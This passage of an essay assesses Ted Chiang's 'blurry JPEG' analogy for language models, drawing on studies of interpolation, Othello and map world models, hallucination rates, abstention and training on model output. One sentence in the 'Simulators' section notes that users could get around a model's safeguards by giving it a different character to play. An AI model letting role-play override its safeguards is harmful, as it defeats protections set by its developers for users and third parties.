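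With more examples, the network's error fell almost as fast as that of least squares, the standard statistical method and the best possible one for this problem. Training had included about 32 million sets of multipliers, and the researchers calculated that using the closest of these would still leave an error of about 0.2, on a scale where always guessing zero scores 1. After 40 examples, the network's error was under 0.01. The network also worked when all the examples had one pattern of plus and minus signs and the question had another, which put the question outside the range of the examples.

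The ability has limits. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained similar networks on a mixture of straight-line functions and sine waves. The networks could fit either kind from a prompt but did badly on functions that combined the two. This result supports Chiang's general suspicion that models depend on what they trained on. But it fits poorly with his explanation, because a model that interpolates should easily handle a blend of two familiar things.

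### Boards, maps and orbits

Chiang also asked whether statistical regularities in text could amount to knowledge of the world. Researchers study this by looking for a world model, an internal representation of what a text describes, which the model uses to make predictions. The best-known example comes from *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which used the board game Othello. They trained a network on about 20 million random games, written only as lists of moves. The training data didn't include the rules or any description of the board. The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal about 0.01% of the time. They also trained a network without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which make up nearly a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on those games was still only 0.02%.

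They then trained a second, small network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from Othello-GPT's internal numbers. The probe was wrong on only 1.7% of squares. A probe might pick up information that the model never uses, so they also changed those numbers to flip a piece on the board they represented. Othello-GPT switched to moves that were legal on the altered board, with an average of about 0.1 errors per position, compared with 2.7 without the change. They got similar results for arrangements of pieces that no legal game could produce, so the model hadn't seen them in any training game.

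Othello is small and has exact rules. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also tested networks on the streets of Manhattan. The researchers trained them on turn-by-turn taxi directions, and nearly every turn the networks proposed was legal. But when the researchers reconstructed the map implied by those turns, it contained impossible streets, some running over the top of others. When they replaced about one turn in a hundred with another legal one, the share of valid trips fell from 99% to about two-thirds for the network trained on shortest routes. A network trained on random routes did much better. Similarly, in Othello, networks trained on random games passed the researchers' tests, while those trained on championship games failed.

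The follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tested a network trained on simulated planetary orbits, which it predicted very accurately. The researchers then trained it a little more to predict the forces on the planets, and looked for the formula that best described its answers. They got nonsensical formulas instead of Newton's law of gravitation, and the formulas changed from one sample of solar systems to another. They also found that networks trained on Othello games tended to treat two different boards as the same if both allowed the same next moves.

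That last result fits the idea of lossy compression better than anything in Chiang's essay. The network keeps what it needs to predict the next move and blurs the rest of the board. But the board it blurs was not in the training data, which consisted of lists of moves. How good a network's map is seems to depend heavily on how varied its training was.

### Replies from philosophy and alignment

In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Cameron Yetman (2025) asks whether these models work entirely by memorization and probabilistic table lookup, or partly by using representations, as animals do. For Yetman, an internal state represents something if it carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Othello-GPT meets these conditions fairly well. The probe shows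 that the network's internal state carries information about the board, and flipping a piece in that state shows that the network uses the information. Yetman concludes that representations drive part of what language models do. He leaves open whether the models represent the world or only features of text, and whether any of this is understanding.

If he is right, the network learned to represent the board because it had to compress its training data. It couldn't store 20 million games, so it needed a shorter way to predict them, and keeping track of the board is one.

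In *Reify This*, Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) object to this whole line of research. They argue that people trying to interpret neural networks commit reification, treating abstractions and statistical artifacts as if they were concrete things. This is a fair warning about probes, since a flexible enough probe can find patterns the model doesn't use. It has less force against experiments in which changing the supposed representation changes the model's behaviour as predicted.

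Some critics wanted to replace Chiang's metaphor with one from *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous alignment writer Janus. On this view, a language model is a simulator, and the characters it produces are simulacra. The prompt sets up a situation, and the model continues it one piece of text at a time. ChatGPT's polite assistant is one such character, which further training has made the default. This view explains two behaviors that Chiang's metaphor does not obviously explain. A model could fail a word problem as itself but solve it when asked to play an algebra teacher, and users could get around its safeguards by giving it a different character to play.

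Alignment writers add that the training objective is a poor guide to what the trained system does. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people also do mathematics. Similarly, a network trained to predict text may contain more than shallow tricks for predicting it.

The simulator view also leaves open how good the simulation is, so a simulated mathematician could still get the mathematics wrong. Chiang has since come close to this view, with his imagined dialogue between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan. He used the dialogue to argue that no one is behind the words, whereas Janus was more interested in how much such a program might be able to simulate.

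### Reasoning and the Riemann hypothesis

By January 2025 Chiang was going further than the claim that models only interpolate. He told Crockett that language models "don't become capable of actual reasoning" as they grow. He attributed this to their architecture, and said they were no more engaged in reasoning than a telephone switchboard. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) had provided evidence for this view a few months earlier, when it reported that adding one irrelevant clause to a school mathematics problem could cut a model's accuracy by up to 65%.

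On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several separately written programs then checked the proof itself. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors or hidden assumptions (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

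Scott Aaronson's *Should GPT exist?*, published in February 2023, the same month as Chiang's essay, used a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of what a frighteningly capable language model might one day produce. Aaronson, a computer scientist, was working on AI safety at OpenAI at the time.

Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, so a proof like this can't pass just by sounding right. There was also no original on the web for Claude to blur. The remaining question is how much of the reasoning was Claude's. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Alpöge, according to which he set the direction. He had the two of them combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the right place to apply them. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

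He gives one step as an example. Stepanov's proof of a related theorem relies on multiplicity, which is hard to find among the whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with chains of a construction called a theta lift. Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum of length X. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but thought people were misreading it. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and Marcus doubted that current AI could have done it alone. The work also depended on Lean and on Mathlib's two million lines of existing mathematics, and medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus compared the result to Deep Blue's 1997 victory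 over Garry Kasparov, which didn't lead to much outside chess. He also said he had not heard of any new techniques or concepts in the proof. Alpöge's account suggests otherwise, although mathematicians are still working out what the proof contains. As of 22 November, Rubinstein's readable 265-page guide still rested on thirteen unproved hypotheses.

Marcus's points limit what the proof shows about reliability in other fields, but the proof still counts against the claim that language models can't reason. Human guidance doesn't explain the steps that surprised the guide, and a checker can only reject bad steps, so something else has to produce the good ones. A defender of Chiang can reply that he was describing models trained on text alone, and that developers have since added training on problems with checkable answers. That is a reasonable defence of what he wrote about GPT-3, but it does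 little to defend his 2025 claim, because he blamed the architecture and was speaking after such training had begun.

### What "interpolation" still rules out

A defender can also argue that the proof is interpolation, since it descends from Stepanov's argument and combines known mathematics, and so perhaps lies "between" existing texts. But the same is true of almost every human proof. If "interpolation" is broad enough to include them, saying that models only interpolate gives no basis for predicting what they will fail to do.

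The strict mathematical definition of interpolation doesn't help either, because language models hardly ever meet it, even when they are doing something trivial. Under that definition, a new point counts as interpolation if it falls inside the region that the known points enclose. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) showed that this almost never happens in spaces of more than about a hundred dimensions with realistic amounts of data, and language models work in thousands. Chiang's own definition, averaging what lies on either side of a gap, makes predictions, but the studies of arithmetic contradict them.

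A weaker claim still holds, that models do better on familiar material even when the same rule applies everywhere. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested this by asking GPT-4 to decode messages in a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The rule works equally well for any message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% correctly when the hidden message was a likely English sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words. The same researchers later tested o1, which OpenAI had trained specifically to reason, and found that it did much better overall but was still more accurate when the answer was likely text.

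## Whether the errors behave like compression artifacts

Language models do better on likely text, and Chiang's account of hallucination predicts a similar pattern for facts. Chiang wrote that if a program reconstructs a text after losing ninety-nine per cent of it, we should expect much of the result to be fabricated. Models should then fabricate most often about facts that few web pages mention, because the compressed copy keeps the least detail about them.

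The errors occur roughly where the compression analogy predicts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong. But when they asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January on three attempts, although his birthday is in the autumn.

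### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues also worked out how often a model should make such mistakes. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this share to estimate that about 20% of similar questions will concern people whose birthdays never appear in the text. Nothing else about a person predicts the date, so the model can only guess, and it should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

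The exact bound is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the share of statements that appear once, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, and *N* is the number of statements in training. With 364 wrong dates and 100 million statements, the two middle terms subtract only about two percentage points. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's confidence departs from the frequencies in the training text. It is usually small after pretraining, because otherwise the model could improve its predictions just by scaling its probabilities up or down. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which appeared nine months after Chiang's essay, had argued for a similar bound but did not allow for models that say "I don't know".

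The size of the model doesn't appear in this formula. A model with unlimited storage would face the same bound, because the missing birthdays were never in the training text for compression to discard. These hallucinations are more like guesses than JPEG artifacts, which replace detail that the photograph once had.

Real models also lose facts they saw in training, since they can store only a small fraction of the text. But some errors don't come from missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, though the word was in the question. The model reads the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K), which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and found the one D. Models also repeat common misconceptions from their training text, which a perfect copy of the web would also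 contain.

### Declining to answer

JPEG software has to give every pixel a colour, whereas a language model can output "I don't know". OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), published with the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
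| No answer | 1% | 52% |

The two models answered about the same number of questions correctly, but the older one gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Lost information can't explain that difference. The newer model mostly stopped guessing, although it still gave more wrong answers than right ones.

Kalai and colleagues blame much of the guessing on how developers test models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no points for "I don't know". On those benchmarks, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average, so developers who want high scores have a reason to produce models that guess.

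Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9. A model that is 60% sure would lose 3 points on average by answering, so it should decline. A model that is 95% sure would gain half a point on average.

This only works if a model has some record of its uncertainty, which pretraining seems to provide. After pretraining, the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its answers on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those answers were right. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers. Compression gives a reason to expect the close match after pretraining, because an arithmetic coder needs extra bits when a model is overconfident. If a well-calibrated model has no information about a birthday,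 it spreads its probability over all 365 dates, and the falsehood appears when the software picks one and presents it as the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds, also studied why it declines some questions. They found that it declines questions about people by default, and that a familiar name suppresses this default. Claude declined when asked about an invented name, but made up an answer after the researchers intervened inside the network. They suggested that hallucinations can arise when a name is familiar enough to suppress the default but the model doesn't have the particular fact.

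A behavioural test in *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) fits that explanation. The researchers asked models about artworks and research papers, some real but obscure and others invented for the test. The models declined to answer more often when the item was invented and guessed more often when it was obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure items leave some trace in the training data, enough to prompt a guess. So models may be most likely to get a fact wrong when they have partly stored it, which fits Chiang's idea of blur better than if the fact were missing entirely.

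Newer models still don't use this information reliably. Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Declining to answer can also mean withholding a correct answer. Anthropic found that, without outside sources, Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower.

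### With and without the web

In 2023 Chiang wasn't sure that engineers could remove the fabrication and keep the rewording, but he expected an answer in the near future.

HalluHard gives a demanding test of this. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming, and had another model ask two follow-ups to each. The models had to cite sources for their factual claims, except in programming. An automated judge looked up the sources, read them in full where it could, and counted a claim as hallucinated if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. For programming, it counted whole answers that used nonexistent packages or functions. These are the percentages hallucinated by the two models that the researchers tested both ways:

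| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved Opus's average error rate, but Opus did slightly worse on programming with it, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law. The researchers chose hard questions, so these rates are much higher than most users would see. OpenAI found in 2025 that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's factual claims were incorrect in ordinary ChatGPT conversations with browsing turned on, compared with 12.9% for the older GPT-4o.

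On the research questions, Opus without search cited a wrong or nonexistent source in 38.6% of its claims, but in 83.9% the source didn't support what Opus said about it. Fan and colleagues think this is because titles appear all over the web, while the details of a paper usually appear only in the paper. This is the study's best evidence for Chiang's account, since the models often kept a paper's title but lost its contents.

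With search, Opus's source errors fell to 7.0% and its content errors to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, they fell to 6.4% and 51.6%. Information lost in compression is a poor explanation for the remaining errors, because the models could look things up, although they often couldn't open PDFs of papers. Chiang's later prediction that a search engine wouldn't make the models reliable fits these results better than the compression account does.

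Progress has also been uneven. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested how often five models recommend software packages that don't exist, a common error in programming. The share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. The best model in an earlier study, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59% in 2024.

In answer to Chiang's question, developers can remove a large part of the fabrication and keep the rewording, though nobody has removed all of the fabrication. They have done this by getting models to decline more questions and by supplying the original text with the question.

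### Training on model output

Errors can also compound. In HalluHard, between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared in later ones, because the model reads its own earlier answers. Chiang expected this to happen on a much larger scale if companies trained new models on the output of old ones. Similarly, a JPEG gains artifacts each time someone resaves it, as does a photocopy each time someone copies the last copy.

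Chiang predicted that OpenAI would keep machine-written text out of GPT-4's training data, and said that doing so would confirm that the analogy was useful. He would drop the analogy if models started producing output "as good as their input," which he suspected would take a major breakthrough.

GPT-4 was a poor test because there was little ChatGPT output to exclude from its training data. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. Pretraining and testing a model of that size takes longer than fifteen weeks, so almost all of its pretraining text must have come from before ChatGPT's release. Earlier models had already put some text on the web by then.

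At first, experiments on later models seemed to support Chiang. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. Rare material disappeared first, and then the output as a whole degraded. Researchers call this model collapse.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, explain the loss with a calculation. A model that learned its predecessor's probabilities exactly would be an identical copy, but each model learns from a finite sample. Suppose one text in a hundred mentions a certain rare bird, and the next model learns from 100 texts. The chance that none of them mentions the bird is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and if that happens, no later generation can get it back. If each generation learns from *N* texts, the probability that two texts picked at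 random will differ falls on average by a fraction 1/*N* per generation. The calculation assumes a model that only counts frequencies, so real networks may lose variety faster or slower.

Human text prevents much of the damage. In the calculation by Zenil and colleagues, if a tenth of each generation's training text comes from the original human collection, each generation retains 90% of the previous one's error, ignoring sampling noise, so 12% remains after 20 generations. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that real models also avoided collapse when the researchers added machine-written text to the human text instead of replacing the human text with it.

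This means the damage depends on how developers use synthetic data, which Zenil and colleagues say are not "intrinsically destructive." That doesn't refute the photocopy comparison, because an office that keeps the original can always copy from it again.

### Answers that pass a check

The photocopy comparison no longer holds when something can check the output. Suppose a model solves a certain mathematics problem 30% of the time. In eight independent tries, it gets at least one right answer with probability 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. The developer uses a reliable checker to discard the wrong answers and trains the next model on the right ones. The model wrote all of this training data, but the data is more accurate than the model's usual output.

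A photocopier has no equivalent of this step. The only way to tell whether a copy is accurate is to compare it with the original, but a proof checker can test a new proof, as Lean did in November 2026 with Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. By identifying which attempts were right, the checker adds information that wasn't in the model's output.

However, a model that scores 30% on a set of problems may solve the same 30% every time and never solve the rest, in which case eight tries are no better than one. This kind of training works best on problems the model sometimes gets right.

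Zenil and colleagues tested whether outside correction helped a small program work out the hidden rule behind a string of ones and zeros. The program started with eight digits and added one in each of 14 rounds. Its accuracy on later digits stayed at about 54%, barely better than chance, when it added its own predictions, but reached 99% when it received the true value of a randomly chosen digit each round. In both cases its rule perfectly fit all the digits it had accepted, so that fit did not indicate progress.

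However, that test gave the program new data, which is more help than checking its answers. The two are equivalent for ones and zeros, because learning that a guess of 0 is wrong tells you the answer is 1. But a checker that rejects a proof doesn't supply a correct one, so the model still has to find it.

Mathematics, games and much of programming have good checkers. Biography and history mostly don't, because the only way to check a birthday is to find a record of it. That means comparing the copy with the original, as Chiang said. Checking long factual answers is also slow. Two postgraduates took about ten hours to extract and check some 120 claims for HalluHard. The automated judge was much faster, but its verdict on whether a source supported a claim differed from theirs about one time in eight. A developer who used such a judge to select training data would let some fabrications through.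 There may be no agreed answer on how good an essay or a legal argument is.

Even formal checkers can fail if people give them the wrong thing to check. For example, a program can pass every test and still not do what its users wanted. Zenil and colleagues also warn against using a similar model as the judge, since it may share the first model's mistakes.

### Whether Chiang's condition has been met

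The philosopher Henry Shevlin reviewed the prediction in *Contra Chiang on machine consciousness*, published in his newsletter, Polytropolis, in June 2026. He credits Chiang with foreseeing the flood of low-quality machine-written text but says that Chiang's prediction about training data failed. According to Shevlin, within a couple of years developers were routinely using model output in both pretraining and later training, and careful benchmarking showed that it can improve performance when used appropriately. He concludes that the analogy was unhelpful because a JPEG is static, whereas these models produce data that improves their successors.

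Shevlin is right about the practice, though he makes the prediction broader than it was. Chiang's prediction was about GPT-4, and he allowed that later models might write text good enough to train on. He proposed judging the quality of such text by whether companies were willing to train on it. Model output now passes that test easily, and governments treat it as worth protecting. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of building its Kimi K3 model by training it on the output of Claude Fable 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that experts doubted this, because Fable had been available for only a few weeks. But the accusation makes sense only if one model's output can help to build another as good as Kimi K3, which ranked fourth on a leading index of model ability.

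In a paper that first appeared in January 2026, Zenil and colleagues mainly argue that training a model to predict text doesn't by itself favour short programs over longer ones that produce the same text, though the paper's title suggests a defence of Chiang. Training rewards matching the probabilities in the training text, however the model does so. Solomonoff induction, by contrast, is an ideal method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Given Chiang's file of a million sums, it would favour the calculator. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network may still find the short program, as Nanda's small network did with addition.

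They also measured how far 26 versions of open models were from an ideal predictor. Each model predicted sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2, and the researchers compared it with a method that only counts how often each digit has appeared. An ideal predictor that gave this method a 10% weight among its hypotheses could never fall more than log₂(10), or 3.32 bits, behind it. After 24 digits, on the sequence where each model did worst, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the counting method, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. For comparison, storing 24 such digits takes 38 bits. On longer sequences, the three best models stopped falling further behind, which an ideal predictor would also do if it gave the counting method less weight.

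These results are evidence against the claim that language models come close to ideal induction, at least on bare strings of digits. They don't measure how much of its training text a model has lost, or show whether its false statements come from that loss. Zenil and colleagues also don't count some of the latest systems, such as Fable, as purely statistical, because those systems combine networks with explicit symbolic methods. On synthetic data they are closer to Shevlin than to Chiang, since they agree that a model can improve by training on its own output when an independent check identifies which of that output is right.

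Developers have therefore met Chiang's condition in mathematics and programming, where they can select output at least as good as the input, but not for obscure facts. A model that answers from its weights alone still makes up so many of these that training on its unchecked answers would add errors, much as he expected.
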